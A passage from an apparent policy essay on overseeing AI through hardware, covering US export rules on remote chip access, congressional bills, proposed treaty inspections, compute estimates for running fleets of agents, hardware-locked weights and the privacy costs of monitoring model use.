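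In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to close this gap. The rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of their full speed, that many chips would take over a year to do 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. INF Tech's chips are considerably faster than H100s, but its deal would have exceeded the limit three times over even if they were not.

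The rule amounts to a worldwide identity check, in which exporters must keep records of how a data centre vets its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed. An operator that later starts renting too much capacity to Chinese companies needs a licence, and operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule takes effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so that period ends in mid-February 2027.

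BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It had long treated cloud computing as outside its export rules, and had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act to change that. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS acted even though the bill had not become law. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. A court would have to decide whether BIS has this authority over rented chips. The order against Anthropic raised much the same question about hosted models.

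The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export code for model weights, which was BIS's only specific control on weights. BIS has, however, tightened its control of the chips used to produce them.

Other companies and governments are adding their own checks. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has stopped selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. If other countries do the same, a company that wants to rent chips secretly will have fewer places to do so.

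### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
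| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS explicit power over remote access | Passed the House in January 2026; not law by mid-November |
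| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |

The AI Overwatch Act could settle part of the argument about BIS's authority over rented chips. The whistleblower bill may well be the cheapest of the five to run, because fines would pay for the rewards and data centre employees can often see things that customs officers can't.

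### Inspection under an international agreement

Stricter proposals would limit training itself, in every country that signed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", meant to stop all training runs above a certain number of operations, and compares the system to taxation. Governments would first write the rules, as they write a tax code. Licences and checks on buyers would then prevent most violations, much as employers deduct tax before paying wages. Finally, auditors would look for the remaining violations.

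A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. Inspectors could then visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the total with the registry. If chips were missing, inspectors would suspect that someone had moved them to a secret site, as they would with missing uranium in a nuclear inspection. They could also review records of how the chips had been used.

Some of Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposals would change the chips themselves, for example by capping the operations a chip can contribute to training or allowing it to connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss similar ideas, including one in which a large cluster would start only if several parties had each approved the job with a digital signature, comparable to the locks on nuclear weapons. But a remote off-switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and everyone with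 a veto would have enormous power over a technology that much of the economy uses. Sastry and colleagues think such measures may be justified only if the expected harm is extreme. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the hardware changes aren't ready, and that they are describing what a pause would need rather than predicting that governments will agree to one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that Rahman works for, has drafted the strictest agreement. As Rahman describes it, the draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal but monitored. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

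These limits are very low. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 21 times the proposed maximum, so nobody could legally repeat a training run that OpenAI finished by early 2023. The registration limit is low enough to help enforce the ban. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single unregistered cluster could hardly train a banned model before someone noticed. But many universities and ordinary companies would have to register, including any that ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, as Hyperstack did.

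Howard's warning about concentrated power applies more strongly to this kind of agreement than to a reporting requirement. A government that can monitor every cluster of 16 chips can learn a lot about its citizens' research and businesses. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving out consumer hardware as far as possible, which is hard to do with limits as low as MIRI's.

### Better training methods and later improvements

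Training keeps getting more efficient, so each year developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

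Bigger budgets, however, create pressure to raise the threshold. As companies use more compute, a limit that affects a few firms today will affect much of the industry, which will ask for a higher one. Regulators therefore face the choice Toner described. They can raise the threshold over time to follow the most advanced models, which Sastry and colleagues also consider more feasible, or lower it to contain a particular dangerous capability, which would eventually cover small companies and hobbyists.

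Specialised models are already a problem for compute limits, since a model trained on good data for one task can need far less compute than a general one. This is presumably why the American order had a separate limit for biology, a thousand times lower than its general one. A regulator can write such an exception only for a danger it has foreseen.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or let it do more computation on each question, as Ansari's comparison of 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ operations illustrated. A law can count later training towards the total or limit it separately, as MIRI's draft does. That works for a company that already reports to a regulator, but it is much harder to apply to someone who downloads a model and improves it privately. A count of training operations doesn't include the extra computation during use, so a regulator would also have to monitor the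 hardware that runs models.

### Developers and countries that refuse to take part

Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could evade oversight by spreading training over many small sites, although the cost rises steeply for the largest models. Rahman recommends stricter registration of clusters, chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures depend more on following purchases and people than on spotting a huge building.

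A country that stays out of such oversight is a bigger problem. The United States and its allies can impose export controls without China's consent because they control most of the chip supply chain. Critics warn that the controls push China to build its own chips, and point to the advanced one that Huawei put in its phones in 2023. Others reply that China was working towards independence well before the controls began. According to Telepolis.pl, the best chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese company, are slower and use more power than Western ones. Chinese developers without foreign chips would therefore still train models, but each model would take more money, electricity or time.

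How long this lasts depends largely on chipmaking equipment, which is harder to copy than the chips. The Match Act would restrict sales of older lithography machines and etching tools that China can still buy. The version introduced in April 2026 gave allies 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist such controls.

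A treaty that limits everyone's training needs both China and the United States. Neither is likely to stop training large models while it suspects the other of continuing. Large data centres are detectable, so each side could watch the other's with its own satellites instead of relying on promises. Each would still need inspectors to find out what the chips inside were being used for.

### Models that already exist

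Controls on chips can prevent or delay the training of new models, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded. The American government has alleged that Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit. If that is true and BIS's November rule completely stops this use, Moonshot's next model might arrive later or be less capable. Kimi K3 would be unaffected, because Moonshot published its weights nearly four months before the rule took effect.

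Even a worldwide ban on large training runs would leave every published model in circulation, along with the means to alter it. Making Dolphin from Qwen 2 took about 0.03% of Qwen 2's training time. The same share of a training run of 10²⁵ operations would be 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is a thirtieth of the fine-tuning limit in MIRI's draft and below the level at which monitoring of training would begin.

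## Overseeing the running of copied models through hardware

People who have downloaded a model still need machines to run it. If those machines are large, a regulator can look for them instead of the copies. How large the machines must be depends on the model and on how much work the owner wants it to do.

### What one copy needs

The weights have to fit in memory, which sets a minimum number of chips:

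chips needed = size of the weights ÷ memory per chip

An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. If Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, as the simple formula suggests, running them takes at least 18 chips (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The released files are slightly bigger and would need 20. Hyperstack used 32, which left memory for users' conversations. A quantised 27-billion-parameter model takes up only 13.5 GB and fits on one consumer graphics card.

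Processing power limits how fast the model can work. To produce a token, the machine multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and these are called the active parameters:

operations per token = 2 × active parameters

Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which in theory is enough for 10,000 tokens a second.

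Real speeds are much lower, because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, a top MacBook Pro's memory can deliver 614 GB a second, and a quantised Qwen3.6-27B takes up 15 GB. The laptop has to read nearly all of that for every token, so it can't produce more than 614 ÷ 15, or about 41 tokens a second, however fast its processor is. A company that serves many customers at once can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, so it produces far more tokens per chip than a private owner does.

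Generating text is also cheaper than training on it. Suppose a model has *N* active parameters. In training, the computer first runs the model on each token, which takes 2*N* operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each weight. These two calculations take about 2*N* operations each, which brings the total to 6*N*. If the developer trained the model on *D* tokens:

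cost of generating *D* tokens ÷ cost of training = 2*ND* ÷ 6*ND* = 1/3

Someone with a copy of a model can generate as much text as the model was trained on using about a third as many operations as training took. In practice, this takes more than a third of the chip time, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

### A fleet of 30,000 agents

A single copy can serve many users, or work as many agents, meaning instances of the model that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose an organisation wants 30,000 agents that each produce 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person types. Together they produce 1.5 million tokens a second. At 10¹¹ operations per token, this takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ a second but achieves only 10% of that:

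chips needed = (1.5 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.1) = 1,500

If the model had trained on 20 trillion tokens, the fleet would generate that many in about five months.

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 1,500 |
| Chips achieve 30% of their full speed | 500 |
| Chips achieve 3% of their full speed | 5,000 |
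| Agents spend two thirds of their time waiting for other software | 500 |
| Model has 10 billion active parameters | about 300 |
| Model has 300 billion active parameters | about 9,000 |

The simple count also leaves out the computation and memory needed to process input. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions on AI hardware, includes sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. The system stores the results of its earlier processing so that it only has to process new tokens, but those results take up memory. If each session needed 5 GB, which is only a guess, 30,000 sessions would fill the memory of 1,875 H100s, leaving no room for the model's weights. The estimate of 1,500 could therefore easily be off by a factor of three or more in either direction.

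The number of chips the fleet needs is likely to fall over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6 times, so the same computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents. If this continued for another year, the fleet would need roughly 850 chips of the same speed.

A standard eight-chip H100 system draws 1.3 kW per chip, so 1,500 chips draw about 1.9 MW before cooling. SemiAnalysis runs a test fleet of more than 1,000 mostly newer chips on about 2 MW, and at that rate 1,500 chips would need up to 3 MW. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records has a capacity of roughly 1 GW, 300 to 500 times as much. The 1,500 chips could share an ordinary data centre with other customers, and a satellite image would not reveal them.

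The chips running copied models could also be spread across many sites. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, but separate copies of a finished model can run without any connection between them. An organisation could put 32 chips in each of 47 buildings, and the chips in each building would use about as much electricity as a few dozen American homes.

A chip registry would have to be very accurate to account for so few chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A registry that lost track of one in a thousand of those chips would miss more than enough computing power for the fleet. Epoch also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. That sum would buy more than 40 such fleets at the price implied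 by INF Tech's deal in Indonesia, which was around $100 million for 2,300 chips.

A regulator who watches only for sites that can train a leading model would therefore miss most places that can run one. Some chip controls do apply to a fleet of this size, which is twice the BIS limit on renting to Chinese companies and nearly a hundred times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Harms that need one answer, a campaign or a workforce

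Whether hardware oversight helps depends on how much computing a harm takes. Some harms need only one answer from a model. A 10,000-token answer on how to make a pathogen more dangerous takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or ten seconds on one H100 at 10% of its speed. No limit on computing power could prevent this without also preventing nearly every other use of a computer. Defences have to come before anyone publishes a model with that knowledge, or when the person orders materials.

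A sustained campaign needs more hardware, but the total is often surprisingly small. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), RAND researcher Puri simulated campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and fake images, each based on a real case. Puri measured the computing needed to generate each type of text, image and audio on an Nvidia V100, an old chip that the United States doesn't restrict, and varied the details to get a range of estimates. A cluster of ten V100s could supply more computing than the upper estimate for every campaign in the study. Someone could buy such a cluster on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

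One of the cases was a network of automated accounts that posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages about Brexit. Assuming 50 tokens per message, 100,000 messages come to 5 million tokens. Willison's home computer, which generated 25 tokens a second, would finish them in less than two and a half days. The messages might not persuade anyone, however, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of under 30 billion parameters are good enough for all these campaigns.

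Hacking campaigns probably need bigger models, so hardware matters more for them. Running 100 agents takes the processing power of only about five H100s if the model uses as many operations per token as Mistral Large 4, but a model as large as K3 needs 20 H100s just to hold its weights. Hyperstack's 32-chip machine cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, but it would have to buy or rent the chips. Identity checks by cloud companies might catch a gang that rents, provided the checks apply to customers this small. The BIS limit of about 750 H100s is too high to cover them.

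If a regulator lowered the limits enough to stop every propaganda campaign, they would also stop legitimate work. Puri compared the campaigns with ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls and training a product recommendation system. Every one of these took more computing than any of the campaigns. Someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the computing that a single biomedical experiment needed.

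The third kind of harm requires many agents running at once. A government might use them to read the messages of a whole population, or a company might run thousands to flood a market with fraudulent products. Puri notes that for mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, more computing directly means more harm. Hardware oversight helps most here, because the operator needs hundreds or thousands of chips for as long as the work goes on. Even if the regulator discovers the operation late, switching off the chips ends the harm. Cost also limits who can do this. Renting 1,500 chips at Hyperstack's price would cost about $26 million a year, which a state or a large company could afford but most criminals could not.

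A government that wants to spy on its own population won't enforce rules against itself. Other countries can restrict its supply of chips, so export controls may be more useful against such a government than domestic law. Halving the number of chips a state can get roughly halves the number of agents it can run, although better software gradually makes up for the loss.

### How soon leading capabilities reach home computers

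Hardware oversight also covers less as smaller machines become able to run better models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The lag depends on the test. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was a point above OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, a lag of about eight months. On LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers, it trailed o1, and the newest models it had passed were from October 2024.

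In late November 2026, Epoch AI's research page on open-weight models still listed this as its latest estimate for consumer hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* has newer evidence on the models themselves. It reports that the best open-weight model that fits on a 128 GB MacBook Pro scored 10 on a later version of the same index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory didn't change in that time. Qwen3.6-27B, whose quantised weights are small enough for a gaming graphics card, scored 46. The improvement is clearly large, but the article reads too much into the index when it calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, since a model that scores 40 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

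Tunguz, an investor who writes a technology blog, reports that a newer version, Qwen3.8-27B, scores 52 on the index. That is one point more than GLM-5.2, a model about 28 times its size. This score is not enough to conclude that a model running on a laptop can now hack as well as GLM-5.2. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so these models may lag further behind in real use than their scores suggest.

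Another rough estimate comes from how quickly models are shrinking. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to reach one fairly modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year. If the size needed for K3's abilities fell at the same rate, it would go from 1.4 TB today to 140 GB in a year and 14 GB in two, which would fit on a gaming card. However, the hardest skills may not compress as easily as the ones in that test.

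People who run models on home computers give up some quality and a lot of speed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the loss from 4-bit weights at 1 to 3 points on the index. The 47-point model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, loses somewhat more because it fits on the laptop only with most of its weights at about 2 bits. Generation slows by 30% to 50% after about 10,000 tokens of context, and the larger models become barely practical beyond 64,000. Agents' sessions can run past 100,000 tokens, so this seriously limits someone who wants a hacking agent, though not someone who wants one answer. Small models also store fewer facts, as Tunguz points out, and have to reason more to compensate. At 25 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning takes 11 hours.

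Americans already own 70 to 80 million personal computers with AI processors, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*. They found that small models running on such devices correctly answered over 80% of single questions from real users, though the hardest ones still needed a data centre. They want the United States to use this idle capacity, which they think would increase the country's capacity for running models by 30–40%. Overseeing all of it would require a regulator to monitor a large share of the country's homes and offices.

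### Weights that only authorised chips can run

Hardware-locked weights, which only authorised chips can decrypt, rely on a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner while the processor is working on it. Locking could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that never leaves the protected part. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, anyone with a copy of this key could forge the chip's answers. A public registry lists a matching key that others can use to check those answers.
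2. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its secure systems. In the stricter version that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, the chips encrypt the weights during training, so even the developer never holds a readable copy.
3. A chip that wants to run the model sends a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running.
4. Whoever controls the decryption key checks the statement against the registry, then sends the key in a form that only this chip can read. The developer could do this, or an oversight body, or several parties who all have to agree.
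5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected part and sends out only the model's answers. If the model needs several chips, they also have to encrypt the weights they pass to one another.

The file would be useless to anyone who stole it. The approved researchers who received LLaMA in 2023 could have run it without being able to leak it. A developer could also let a foreign data centre host a closed model with less fear of theft. If the permissions to run the model expired after a month, the developer could withdraw it by not renewing them.

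Locking wouldn't stop an authorised user from asking for something harmful, or a competitor from distilling the model's answers. Al Ramiah and colleagues stress that it also wouldn't stop misuse by the laboratory that trained the model. Locking also has to work every time. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares it to digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people from copying films. Pirates need to break the protection on only one copy of a film before everyone can have it. Similarly, if a skilled attacker extracted the weights from a single chip, they could be copied like any other file.

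Other designs tie the weights to hardware more loosely or more tightly. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) tested both "soft" locks, which make a model run badly on the wrong hardware, and "hard" locks, which bind it to a particular machine. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes a much tighter design, in which the company Taalas builds one model's weights permanently into the circuits of a chip. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a standard AI chip. Customers get no file to copy, but they also can't update the model, and Taalas still needs the original weights to design the chip.

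Some versions of locking could be ready sooner than others. Nvidia's H100 already has a trusted execution environment, and *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that developers can protect weights on existing hardware. But Ansari estimates that running models in such environments is two to three years away, because none of the four large providers in the study offered it to customers of their model services. A lock controlled by an outside body needs changes to the chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take one to five years. Locks for home devices seem to be at an early stage. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licensed weights that can't be moved between devices, and describes this use of secure hardware as new.

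None of these methods can lock a model whose weights are already public. Thousands of people have readable copies of Moonshot's K3, for example, and those copies would still run if Moonshot encrypted its own.

Restricting the chip instead of the file would avoid this problem. Under "offline licensing", another proposal that Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss, each chip could do a fixed number of operations before its owner needed a new licence. The limit would apply to any model, including a published one. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 nearly four months at 10% of its full speed, and would cover about 10 billion tokens from Mistral Large 4. This would constrain someone running a fleet of chips, but not someone who wants a single answer. Manufacturers could add the limit to existing chips through a software update within a year, according to an estimate the paper cites, but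 a well-equipped owner might be able to remove it. Chips that nobody updated would keep working without a licence.

### The privacy of people who use models

Monitoring the use of AI models is more sensitive than monitoring their training, because a record of prompts can reveal someone's illness, debts or politics, while a record of a training run reveals a company's plans. In *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues for running models at home partly on privacy grounds. He points out that a cloud provider can see its customers' questions and any documents they upload. He adds that one security organisation has urged the US government to work with AI companies to share "suspicious patterns of user behavior".

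Stanley doesn't expect everyone to switch. Anyone can run their own email server, but most people use Gmail because it is easier. He thinks having the option matters, as an escape valve. Dunnmon and colleagues add that spreading AI over millions of devices makes it harder for anyone to collect data in bulk, and keeps some of it working when a data centre fails.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the regulator monitors. Counting chips or measuring a building's electricity use reveals almost nothing about individuals, and it might be enough to prompt an inspection of a fleet of 1,500 chips. To catch a person who asks for one dangerous answer at home, the authorities would have to read what people type on their own computers. That would be the most intrusive kind of monitoring, and people could still avoid it by running a downloaded model on a disconnected computer.

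Monitoring between these extremes is harder to judge. A cloud company that only counts chip-hours can't distinguish 100 hacking agents from 100 agents answering customers' complaints, and privacy technology may prevent it from looking more closely. Trusted execution environments, which could lock a developer's weights, also let people rent chips without the cloud company seeing their data. A hospital could use one to run a downloaded model on patients' records, but a gang could also use one to attack the hospital with the same model. In both cases, the cloud company would know who was paying and for how many chips, but not what the model was doing.
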